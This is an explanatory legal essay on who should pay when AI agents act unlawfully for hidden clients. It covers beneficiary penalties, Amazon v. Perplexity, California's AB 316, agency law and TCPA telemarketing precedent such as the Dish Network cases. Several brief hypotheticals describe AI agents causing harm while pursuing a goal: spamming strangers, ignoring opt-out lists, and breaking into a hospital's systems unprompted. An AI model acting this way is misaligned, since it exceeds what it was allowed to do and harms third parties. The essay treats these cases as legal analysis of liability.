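# Penalizing those who benefit from harmful AI agents

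## AI agents, hidden clients and the choice of whom to penalize

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. People use agents to shop, post, trade and negotiate, and some of what the agents do for them breaks the law. It is then not obvious who should pay the fine or damages, because the software owns nothing, the person who started it may own very little, and the person who profited may be hard to identify.

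One answer is a beneficiary penalty, a legal sanction that falls on a person because they gained from the unlawful act, whether or not they ran the software themselves. American lawmakers and judges have already tried versions of it on telemarketing, junk faxes and email spam, and most of the evidence on how it might work for AI agents comes from those efforts.

### Who stands behind an agent

An AI agent does more than answer questions as a chatbot does. It takes a goal, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an email account. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), likens language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't specified whether the agent may use any platform,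 whether it should report back along the way, or whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents or people. On one reading, an agent that makes the money by flooding strangers with advertisements has done what its user asked.

An AI agent usually involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or firm that sets a particular agent running and could stop it. The client is the person or firm the operator runs it for. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, somebody who installs a shopping agent on a laptop and sends it to look for headphones is both operator and client. A marketing agency that runs agents for a dozen shops is an operator with twelve clients. Legal writing on AI often uses "deployer" for something close to the operator and "user" for either the operator or the client, which can hide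 the difference between them.

The word "agent" also has an older legal meaning. Under the Restatement of Agency, the standard American summary of this area of law, an agency relationship arises when two parties agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A marketing firm can be its customer's agent in this sense, but an AI agent probably cannot, since it is doubtful that software agrees to anything. The distinction matters because a court that finds an agency relationship between two people may impose vicarious liability, which makes one of them pay for the other's wrong.

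A hidden client is one whom the affected people cannot see. Most of the evidence an agent leaves points to its operator, who holds the email accounts and phone numbers, pays for the computing and has the contract with the developer. The client may have done no more than make a private agreement and a bank transfer. Some clients hide deliberately, but delegation can also hide a client unintentionally. In Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives one task to an agent, which splits it among thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. A client who uses an agent to advertise a product is harder to hide, because the advertisement has to lead buyers to the product, but an agent that posts fake complaints about a restaurant need not mention the rival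 restaurant that paid for them.

### The supplement seller

Suppose a company that sells dietary supplements pays an operator $5,000 to find customers. The operator's AI agents send 1,000,000 messages, all unlawful, say because the recipients never agreed to receive them. The seller earns a $50,000 profit. Each recipient suffers 20 cents of harm in lost time and annoyance, for a total of $200,000. The operator has $2,000 in assets.

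For each message, the seller pays half a cent and earns five cents, while the recipient loses 20 cents. That is too little to give any one recipient much reason to complain, let alone sue. If all the recipients sued the operator together and won the full $200,000, they could collect at most $2,000, or a fifth of a cent each, before legal fees. The operator is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets for a fine or a damages award to matter. The seller keeps its profit and can hire another operator next month.

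### Choosing a target

The proposal is to penalize whoever gained from an agent's act when that act is already unlawful. In the example, that is the seller.

Because of the word "already", the rule determines only who pays, and other law determines what is illegal. If the recipients had signed up for the messages, making them legal, the seller could have made the same $50,000 and owed nothing, however annoying the messages were and however little a human had to do with writing them. The rule also doesn't set the size of the penalty. A court might take the seller's profit, charge it for the harm, or do something harsher, and those choices have very different effects. The rule doesn't protect anyone else either, so a court could still take the operator's $2,000.

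A rule that penalizes whoever gained needs a definition of gain. The operator also gained its fee, the developer gained whatever it charged for the use of its model, and the firm that shipped the supplements gained business. A statute that penalized "whoever gained" without defining the term would reach all of them.

The obvious alternative targets are the software, the operator and the developer, and each has a different weakness.

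Punishing the software itself would mean something like deleting it or barring it from a service. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual tools for controlling human agents, will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. A simpler problem in the supplement case is that if the operator's agents are shut down, the operator only has to start new ones, and the seller loses nothing.

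The operator is the natural first choice, being closest to the act and able to stop it. Much thinking about AI liability starts from control. Weinstock, with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, proposes treating AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated animals, according to how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can answer for them. In Farrar's account, an error-prone city chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes, and an AI system that ranks emergency-room patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. The scheme is sensible where owners have money. Applied to the supplement messages, it would most naturally penalize the operator, and so recover only $2,000.

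Developers have money, and changing a model changes the behavior of every agent built on it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that AI companies should be liable for what their systems do, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps in liability for agents are widest for model developers. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault or knowledge) on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. A plaintiff would then have to show that the company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded the model. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI providers, is more hopeful and argues that existing consumer-protection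 and product-liability law can address much of the problem. The developer may well be the right target for a catastrophic failure, such as an agent that breaks into a hospital's systems unprompted. It is a less suitable target for the supplement messages, because writing a million sales messages is legal for most customers who ask for it, and the developer may have no way of knowing which recipients gave consent.

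The beneficiary rule is attractive because the seller knows what it sells and whom it hired, and has the profit. The danger is that the rule could also penalize someone who gained from an act without ordering it, wanting it or knowing about it.

### The law in 2026

Of these targets, existing law rules out only the AI agent. It has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company owe duties, own property and be sued, so a court must attribute its acts to a person or company that does. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, identifies the difficulty as deciding whether that is the programmer, the model developer, the end user or the institution that deployed the system. A version of this problem arose in American contract law in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the Act upholds contracts that an "electronic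 agent" helped to make if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, and leaves judges to decide when it is.

Most writers on the question assume that a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it, a user directs it, and liability falls somewhere among those three. Srinivasan (2026) finds this assumption in California's new statute on AI defenses and a similar one in the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties between providers and deployers. The supplement seller does not clearly fit any of these roles. It did not build or deploy the system, and it may never have typed an instruction.

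#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American decision concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its California counterpart. One of its complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), was that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case is decided. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth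 Circuit paused the injunction within days and threw it out on August 4, 2026.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the one who accessed Amazon had to be either Perplexity or the user. Amazon argued that the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers steered it. Perplexity answered that its own computers never entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser and the screenshots traveled to Perplexity separately. The court sided with Perplexity and held that the user accessed Amazon. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy,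 2026) recounts that the judges worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using agents.

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly did not address whether Perplexity could escape liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims (civil suits for harm). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other questions the court did not decide, including whether the access was unauthorized and whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. A developer that controls its agent more closely might still count as the one gaining access. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its own users through its terms of service. The ruling concerns only Amazon's likelihood of success at an early stage of the case. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further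 request from Amazon, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

The court's reasoning does not support reading the decision as a step toward penalizing beneficiaries, even though the court looked past the developer to the shopper, who gets the goods. A Comet user is operator, client and beneficiary all at once, so the court had no need to separate the roles. The deciding factor was whose browser communicated with Amazon, not who benefited. Suppose the supplement operator's agents had collected their million addresses by breaking into a retailer's customer database. The same reasoning would point first to the operator, who directed the agents, and the seller would be a step further removed.

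Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's account, recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, a company whose software grabbed scarce event tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave the software to ticket brokers, who ran it with some continuing help from RMG and got the tickets. Goldman wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have to pursue only the brokers. He also wonders what that reasoning means for Perplexity's users, whom the court has identified as the people doing the accessing.

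#### AB 316 and the June 2026 executive order

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind more than sales agents. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from her office, she pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the wording also covers agents. If the supplement recipients sue in California, the operator cannot argue in its defense that the agents chose to send the messages on their own.

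The statute removes a defense but creates no new liability, so a plaintiff must still show that the defendant broke some other law. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. For a hidden client, much depends on the word "used." The section defines artificial intelligence but not use, and a seller that paid for customers and never asked how the operator would find them could plausibly argue that it used a contractor, not artificial intelligence. If a court agreed, the statute would not bar the seller from raising the defense.

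Federal criminal policy has also moved toward penalizing the people behind the software. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage computers, or to further another crime in the course of a break-in. The order names three existing statutes, on identity-document fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for later criminal or unlawful use. It creates no new offense, because a president cannot do that by executive order.

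The supplement messages would mostly fall outside it, since sending unwanted advertising is not a break-in. If the operator's agents did steal the address list, prosecutors could easily treat the operator as a person who utilizes AI. The seller's position would depend on what it knew and intended when it paid the $5,000, because profit alone does not make someone guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime under ordinary criminal law.

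## What it means to benefit from an agent's act

A person is a beneficiary of an act, whether or not they ordered it, if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. The gain can therefore be smaller than it first appears. If a tenth of the supplement seller's $50,000 profit came from people who would have bought the supplements anyway, the unlawful messages earned it only $45,000.

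The definition includes even the firm that shipped the bottles, so benefiting cannot be wrong in itself. It also misses some people who behaved badly, because it counts only actual gains. If the million messages had sold nothing, the seller would still have ordered the campaign and the recipients would still have suffered $200,000 of harm, but only the operator would have gained. Some legal rules deal with this by asking whether a person meant to gain.

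### Control, authorization and knowledge

Benefit is easy to confuse with control (being able to direct or stop the act), authorization (having asked for it) and knowledge (knowing of it). Someone who sends an agent to buy headphones has all four. In the supplement campaign, they are split among different parties. The operator has control, since it can shut its agents down, but it gains only a fee. The seller gains most of the money. It asked for customers, though perhaps not for unlawful messages, and it may not know how the operator found those customers. A rival supplement company that receives one of the messages knows about the campaign but can only lose by it.

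Authorization is often the hardest of these to establish because clients seldom explicitly ask for an unlawful act. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a person acts with actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act that way, so a hint can be enough. A seller that pays half a cent a message to reach a million strangers, and never asks whether they agreed to be contacted, may have given the operator good reason to think it doesn't care about consent. If its contract instead requires proof of consent for every recipient, the operator has reason to think it does care.

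### When one person pays for another's wrong

In the most familiar form of vicarious liability, employers are liable for what their employees do. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did not order the act, know about it or act carelessly. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or engage in other conduct subject to the employer's control, but not when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

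If one of the seller's own marketing employees ran the supplement campaign, using the AI agents to raise the company's sales, the company would be liable for any resulting tort, usually even if it had told its staff to obey the law. If the same employee used the office software at night to advertise a cousin's gym, the company probably wouldn't be liable, even if some of the gym's new members then discovered the company's supplements. Liability depends on whom the employee meant to serve, so an accidental gain to the employer doesn't create it.

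Some states have dropped the question of motive. California courts ask whether the risk was typical of the employer's business or broadly incidental to it, according to decisions collected in Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*. Under this test, an employer can be liable for things it could not have controlled. A company whose business is mass messaging would have trouble arguing in California that unlawful messages were an unusual risk.

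The employer's rule probably doesn't cover the supplement seller, however, because it hired an outside operator. Under the Restatement, the rule applies only to workers whose principal can control how they do the job. Somebody who promises a result and chooses their own methods is an independent contractor, and the client is generally not liable for a contractor's torts. An operator with a dozen clients and its own software and accounts looks like a contractor. The client can still be liable in some cases, for instance if it chose the contractor carelessly or tried to hand off a duty that the law does not let it delegate. But by moving the campaign out of its own marketing department, the seller could keep the same profit and avoid most of the liability.

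A client can still sometimes be bound through apparent authority. This exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for another person, and that belief is traceable to the other person's own words or conduct. If the seller's website lists the operator as its official sales partner, customers may be able to hold the seller to what the operator's AI agents promise them. If an AI agent merely says it represents the seller, and the seller has done nothing to support the claim, there is no apparent authority.

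The doctrine is therefore nearly useless against a hidden client, who has shown the public nothing. A separate rule in the Restatement stops such a client, called an "undisclosed principal", from relying on private limits that an outsider would not have expected. A collector who secretly buys paintings through an operator and privately caps the price at $10,000 may have to honor a $12,000 deal if a buyer's representative would normally have the power to make it. This rule helps people who made a deal, so it does little for a restaurant owner whose rival paid for fake complaints.

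Under the doctrine of ratification, a person who learns of an unauthorized act and knowingly accepts its benefits can become responsible for it as though they had authorized it from the start. They cannot keep the profitable part of a transaction and disown the rest. Keeping the gain matters because it is evidence of consent. But whoever did the act must have been acting for that person, or claiming to, and a person who keeps the proceeds without knowing the material facts has not ratified the act.

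### Why Diamantis requires both control and benefit

The employer's rule runs into a different difficulty when software does the work. An employee who sets up a sensible system may have done nothing wrong when that system later injures someone. The software itself has no scope of employment and cannot intend to serve the company. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes treating an algorithm as an employee when a corporation has substantial control over it and gains substantially from it. If such an algorithm causes harm, the corporation would be liable just as if a human employee had caused it.

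An earlier article, *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021), argues at length for requiring both control and benefit. The control condition is meant to help prevent harm, since the threat of a lawsuit improves software only if it falls on a company that can redesign or modify the software, override its decisions or switch it off. The reason for requiring benefit is fairness. When a court fines a corporation, the money ultimately comes from shareholders, employees and creditors, few of whom could have prevented the wrong. Diamantis justifies making them pay on the grounds that they also share in the gains when things go well. *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (Diamantis, 2020), a short version of the argument, calls liability unfair where the company never sought to benefit and unproductive where it lacks the control to fix the algorithm.

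A rule based on control alone, or on benefit alone, would penalize the wrong people. A company that runs a social media platform has every kind of control over it, yet a user may still use the platform for identity theft. If the company has kept up responsible oversight, Diamantis thinks that automatically holding it liable would achieve nothing and be somewhat unfair. A rule based on benefit alone would make Google's users liable for its privacy violations, because they seem to benefit more from search than Google does. Estimates of what Google earns from each user run from about $10 to $359, while some economists put the value of search to an average user at $17,500, nearly fifty times the higher estimate. These figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but users would still benefit more even if the figures were off by a large margin.

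Uber clearly meets the two-part test in the case of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom one of its self-driving cars killed in 2018. Uber designed, monitored and modified the cars, could shut them down or override them, and stood to gain from them. The case of Wanda Holbrook, whom a factory robot killed, is less clear. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, gained from the robot but apparently did not design it and may have had no power to change it. If it had no such power, Diamantis would look to whichever company did.

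Companies that run their own software will usually meet both conditions because, as Diamantis observes, a company tends to use whatever it controls for its own profit. An arrangement with a hidden client separates control from benefit. The supplement operator controls the agents and collects a fee, so it may well meet both conditions, but it has only $2,000. The seller profits but does not control the software.

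The test might still cover the seller. Diamantis counts indirect control, where one company has the legal or economic influence to make another act, and a client can usually threaten to stop paying. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to "substantial" control. Diamantis concedes that such a vague word makes lawsuits expensive and hard to predict, but expects a precise threshold would be worse because companies would divide up their powers and earnings to stay below it. Hiring an outside operator is one cheap way to do that.

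The 2021 version of the proposal settles only whether the corporation acted. A plaintiff or prosecutor would still have to prove whatever knowledge, intent or carelessness the particular law requires, so the supplement seller could meet both conditions and win anyway.

### Giving back a gain

The law of unjust enrichment treats innocent beneficiaries more gently. They may have to give up a gain that it would be unfair to keep, even though they did nothing wrong. American securities regulators use a version of this against "relief defendants", who hold the proceeds of someone else's violation but are not accused of one themselves.

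The First Circuit's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Haydée Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz Monge* (2023) shows the limits on recovering money from people who benefit from someone else's wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Luis Jimenez Carrillo of securities fraud and sought money from his former wife, Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz, without alleging that she knew of the fraud. Carrillo had bought her a BMW with the proceeds in 2017, and the SEC wanted its price of $134,500, plus $35,304 in interest. The trial judge ordered her to pay, but the appeals court reversed. It held that the SEC must prove both that the person received ill-gotten funds and that they have no legitimate claim to them.

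Recipients have a legitimate claim if they gave value in return that was more than nominal compared with what they received, but not if they received a gift. The judges remarked that five dollars for a new Rolls-Royce would not be enough. Sanchez-Diaz had accepted sole custody of the couple's son and given up the chance to go back to court for more child support, which was enough, and she did not have to show that it was worth as much as the car. On the same principle, employees who did real work for a fraudulent company can generally keep their wages.

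Even when the SEC wins, it can recover only a limited amount through disgorgement. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court capped disgorgement at a wrongdoer's net profits after legitimate expenses, as Law360's *How 9th Circ. Ruling Deepens SEC Disgorgement Circuit Split* recounts. According to Business Law Today, a relief defendant stands in for the wrongdoer only so that the government can recover those gains. A penalty isn't limited in this way. An innocent person who gives back exactly what they gained is no worse off than if the wrong had never happened, but one who also pays a penalty is worse off because of an act they had no part in. Giving back the gains can still be difficult in practice. Sanchez-Diaz, for example, had traded in the 2017 BMW by the time the SEC sued, so she would have had to find the money elsewhere.

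This remedy probably would not reach the supplement seller, even one that honestly believed every recipient had agreed to the messages. The seller's money came from buyers who got supplements in return. Most recipients bought nothing, and they lost time and patience, which the seller cannot give back. The remedy fits best when the gain is the victim's own money. A legislature that wanted the seller to surrender its profit from unwanted messages would probably have to pass a statute that expressly required it.

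### Five tests on the same cases

Lawmakers could penalize everyone who gained from unlawful messages, only the person whose product the messages advertised, or only the person on whose behalf the sender acted. They could also require that a person who gained also knew about the unlawful messages or controlled them. A seller that knowingly orders unlawful messages and supervises the sending meets all of these tests, but the tests give different results for most other people who gain.

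The table applies them to five cases in which AI agents have sent large numbers of unlawful messages. The supplement seller is the one already described. The band did nothing, but a devoted fan used agents to promote its new album, and sales rose. The shareholder owns a few shares in the supplement company. The customer paid $18 for a $20 bottle because cheap unlawful advertising let the seller cut its price. The tea company never hired anyone, but an operator claiming to work for it promoted its tea in the hope of earning a commission. The company found out after the orders had come in, and kept the money.

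| Who might pay | Gained | Was advertised | Sender acted on their behalf | Gained and knew | Gained and controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement seller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it knew the operator's methods | Perhaps, through its contract |
| Band | Yes | Yes | Not in agency law | No | No |
| Shareholder | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Customer | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No |
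| Tea company | Yes | Yes | Only if it ratified | Yes, once it found out | Of the sales, but not the messages |

The shareholder and the customer count as beneficiaries only if any gain is enough, and it is hard to see what good penalizing them would do. Neither could have prevented the messages. The shareholder will already bear part of any fine on the company, so a separate penalty would charge the same person twice for the same gain. The customer resembles the Google user and probably could not even be ordered to give the money back. The First Circuit would not take an asset from an innocent person merely because, by some accounting, they had bought it at a discount, and $18 is more than a nominal price for a $20 bottle.

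The band is a harder case. An investigator could apply the advertising test by reading a single message, without access to anyone's contracts or bank records, which helps when the client is trying to hide. But the message would look the same whether the band paid for it, a fan sent it out of love, or an enemy sent it to get the band into trouble.

Asking on whose behalf the fan acted separates these possibilities only if "on behalf of" has a settled meaning. In everyday English the phrase can mean "for the good of", and the fan did act for the good of the band. In agency law it implies consent and control, and neither existed between the fan and the band. The US Federal Communications Commission has had to interpret the same phrase for telemarketing calls. Whichever meaning a statute adopts, this test has an advantage over the advertising test because it can cover the restaurant owner who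 pays for fake complaints about a rival, even though those complaints advertise nobody.

The knowledge and control tests both protect the band, but they also give the supplement seller a reason to keep its distance. If liability depends on knowledge, the seller is safest if it never asks how the operator finds customers. Even if it asked, it might learn nothing. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* warns that AI can cause harm without any person or company having the state of mind that the law requires. The seller might ask for customers, the operator might tell its agents to get as many replies as possible, and the agents might ignore the list of people who had opted out. If neither the seller nor the operator knew about this, a strict knowledge test would hold neither liable.

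Whether a client has control depends on how much weight a court gives the contract. Nearly every paying client has control if the power to cancel the contract is enough, but hardly any does if the client must have supervised the sending. I expect most of the argument in a real case to be about this, because the other facts about the seller are easy to state.

It also matters when a beneficiary learns of the act, as the tea company's case shows. When the messages went out, the company did not know about them, could not control them and had no relationship with the sender, so a penalty for them could not have made it act differently. Once it knew, it could refuse further orders from the operator's links or refund those it had already filled. If it kept the money knowing what the operator had done in its name, a court could find that it had ratified the messages and treat it as though it had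 authorized them. If it had never found out, it could owe at most its profit under the law of unjust enrichment, and perhaps not even that, since the customers got their tea.

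## Robocalls: when a seller answers for its telemarketers

American telemarketing law has had to settle what it means to call someone "on behalf of" a seller. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, when, by its count, more than 300,000 salespeople were calling over 18 million Americans every day. Section 227(b) of the Act forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice to people who have not consented. Section 227(c) is the basis of the do-not-call rules, which bar telemarketers from making sales calls to home numbers on a national registry.

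The two sections give people different rights to sue. Anyone who gets an unlawful prerecorded call can sue over "a violation", and section 227(b) does not specify who besides the caller might have to pay. A person on the registry can sue only after more than one unlawful call within twelve months "by or on behalf of the same entity". The government can also enforce both sections.

### Two judges, one satellite company

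In 2007 Philip Charvat sued EchoStar, whose satellite television business is now Dish Network, over 30 sales calls, 27 of them prerecorded. EchoStar replied that independent retailers had made the calls. A federal judge in Ohio applied the state's agency law, under which the test is whether the hiring party can control the "manner or means" of the work. EchoStar set the programming and prices and could drop a retailer that broke telemarketing law. But the retailers decided how to market and whom to call, so the judge ruled for EchoStar.

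Two years later the United States and four states sued Dish in Illinois over calls by its dealers. The judge thought the plain meaning of "on behalf of" included acting for another's benefit, so the government did not have to allege a formal agency relationship. That judge and the appeals court in Charvat's case both then left the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA.

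### The FCC's 2013 ruling

The FCC addressed this question in *The Joint Petition Filed by DISH Network* (2013), a declaratory ruling. The Act makes it unlawful to initiate a forbidden call, and the FCC read "initiate" to mean taking the steps needed to physically place the call. The states had argued that a seller initiates its telemarketers' calls by paying for them, since nobody would make the calls otherwise. The FCC found this too broad, because on that logic a manufacturer would initiate any call made by a shop that resold its products. Under the FCC's reading, a seller could still initiate a call, for example by giving the telemarketer detailed instructions on when and how to make it.

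A seller that does not initiate a call may still be vicariously liable for it under the federal common law of agency. The FCC applied this standard, which includes apparent authority and ratification as well as ordinary agency, to both prerecorded calls and do-not-call violations. It listed evidence that could support apparent authority, such as a telemarketer's access to the seller's customer records, permission to use the seller's trademark, or a sales script that the seller wrote or approved. A seller would also be responsible if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that an authorized telemarketer was breaking the law and did not take effective steps to stop it.

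The FCC's reasons would apply almost unchanged to hidden clients of AI agents. The seller is best placed to supervise its telemarketers, who are often unable to pay a judgment, abroad or impossible to identify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has its own telemarketing rule, pointed out that a seller may have thousands of marketers, so suing a few of them changes little. Consumers told the FCC that callers hid their numbers and named the seller only after someone showed interest. They also said that unlawful calls stopped when lawsuits gave Dish enough reason to stop them. These are reports from people who had complained about the calls, several with experience suing over them, rather than measurements. But people who receive the calls are well placed to notice whether they stop.

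Dish warned that wider liability would be unpredictable and unlimited. Its competitor DirecTV predicted that sellers would stop using independent retailers, and that telemarketers who could shift the cost to sellers would break the law more often. The FCC replied that sellers can choose reputable telemarketers, monitor them and write contracts that make them cover any losses. Telemarketers also remain liable, so they still have a reason to obey the law.

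The FCC concluded that a call made for a seller's benefit, "without more", does not make the seller liable. But it saw no reason to excuse a seller that had authorized a telemarketer to market its goods, because the seller could have supervised the telemarketer even if it never did. This comes close to making every paying client liable, but this part of the ruling has the least legal force. When Dish challenged the paragraphs containing it, the FCC conceded that they were not meant to bind anyone, and a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge for that reason in January 2014. Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law* concludes that judges are free to disregard the paragraphs.

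### The case for reading "on behalf of" more widely

The Justice Department wanted the FCC to leave agency law out. "Agency Law Has No Place in the TCPA," it wrote in 2011, calling agency law "highly malleable" and noting that courts applied competing versions. It argued that "on behalf of" should have its ordinary meaning. Dictionaries define the phrase as "in the interest of" or "for the benefit of" as well as "as a representative of", and the FTC and the states drew on the same definitions. Federal lawyers also argued that the seller "initiates" a call made on its behalf, which would have extended the broader reading to prerecorded calls.

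FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai took a position in between. In his partial dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*, he agreed that only the telemarketer initiates the call and that agency law governs prerecorded calls. But for do-not-call violations, he would have made the seller liable whenever a telemarketer calls on its behalf, even if the seller has no control over the telemarketer.

Pai argued mainly from the statute's text. Congress put "on behalf of" in the do-not-call section and left it out of the prerecorded-call section, and legislators do not normally use different words to mean the same thing. Under the majority's approach, deleting the phrase would change nothing. The majority conceded that the do-not-call section might support broader liability if read "on a blank slate". But the FCC's existing regulations used the same phrase for both kinds of call, and the majority thought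 that changing its meaning would require a formal rulemaking with public comment. Pai objected that this let the agency's rules determine the meaning of the statute they are supposed to follow.

Pai's second argument concerns the requirement of more than one call. Suppose two telemarketers each call the same registered number to sell the same company's product, and only one of them is legally the company's agent. He argued that on the majority's reading, the person who answered could not sue anyone, not even the telemarketers, because only one call was "by or on behalf of" the company. Pai would have required only a showing that both calls advertised the same seller's product.

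Pai also relied on a defense that exists only in the do-not-call section. A defendant escapes liability if it has "established and implemented, with due care, reasonable practices and procedures" to prevent unlawful solicitations. Pai inferred that Congress had made sellers liable for telemarketers they don't control, but excused sellers that take care. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company that makes its own calls, or closely controls the firm that makes them, can also call a registered number by mistake despite taking care. The defense would therefore be useful even if sellers were liable only under agency law.

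Pai suggested that Congress would treat do-not-call violations more severely because they override an express wish, since people have to put their numbers on the registry themselves. He also pointed out that equating "on behalf of" with agency could disturb other rules that use the phrase. For instance, the FCC exempts certain calls made "on behalf of" charities, and many charities hire independent contractors who may not be their agents. The majority answered that the charities themselves had described the exemption as resting on agency principles.

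Pai also complained that the majority had stretched agency law. Apparent authority has to rest on the seller's own words or conduct, but someone who gets an unwanted call has usually dealt only with the telemarketer and doesn't know whether it can log in to the seller's customer database.

Pai's rule also has a weakness. Pai would exclude independent resellers such as big-box stores, but describes the due-care defense as protecting sellers from calls by "unaffiliated telemarketers", which suggests that sellers would otherwise be liable for those calls. A large company with a compliance department would have "practices and procedures" to point to, but a band that had never considered telemarketing would have none if a fan phoned a million registered numbers to promote its album.

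### United States v. Dish Network

The Illinois case went to trial in 2016. After five weeks of evidence, the judge found that Dish and its agents had committed more than 65 million violations of telemarketing law and ordered it to pay $280 million. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided Dish's appeal in March 2020 in *United States of America v. Dish Network L.L.C* (2020), an opinion by Judge Easterbrook. Dish did not contest any of the trial judge's findings of fact.

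The appeal concerned four of about 50 "order-entry retailers", firms that sold Dish subscriptions nationwide by phone. They typed each order directly into Dish's computer system. Dish then installed the equipment, collected the customer's money and paid the retailer a commission.

The trial judge mainly reasoned that Dish had caused the violations simply by hiring others to sell its service, because the FTC's rule forbids a seller to "cause" a telemarketer to break it. On this view, any link in the chain of events is enough. Easterbrook was skeptical and wrote, "To engage a contractor is to cause calls, but not necessarily violations." He reasoned that some retailers would also break the speed limit or steal from customers, and it would be odd to say that Dish caused those offenses by trying to sell television. The judges were equally doubtful of Dish's narrower definition and left the question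 open, since the state claims depended on agency anyway.

Dish's contract with the retailers contained a clause denying any agency relationship. The court gave it no effect, because parties who create an agency relationship in substance cannot undo it by calling it something else. The same contract required retailers to obey all "Business Rules", which covered almost any requirement or procedure Dish chose to set and which Dish could change at any time "for any reason or no reason". The judges thought this gave Dish complete control over the retailers' performance. The retailers also held no inventory and resold nothing. The Ohio judge in Charvat's case had read EchoStar's retailer contracts and found too little control. The two courts may have been reading different agreements, but the contrast shows how much can depend on which clause a judge emphasizes.

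Because the retailers were Dish's agents, the law treated Dish and its retailers as one seller, which had to honor a single list of people who had asked not to be called. Otherwise a household could tell one retailer to stop calling and still get calls from another. The same problem would arise if a client's AI agents ran on several operators' systems and each operator kept its own opt-out list.

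Other calls were unlawful regardless of the lists, including calls to numbers on the national registry. For these, the court applied the rule that a principal is liable if it learns of its agents' illegal behavior, does nothing, and keeps receiving the gains. The trial judge had found that Dish knew what the retailers were doing. Dish argued that it had told them to follow the law, but the court held that such a generic instruction does not protect a principal whose agents break the law while doing their assigned job. The court distinguished a case in which a small business's marketing firm had sent faxes far beyond the area the business had authorized.

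Dish also claimed not to have known about each call, but the law attributes an agent's knowledge to its principal. The retailers knew they were making millions of calls to win customers for Dish, so Dish legally knew it too. A client therefore gains little by not asking questions if its operator is legally its agent and knows the facts.

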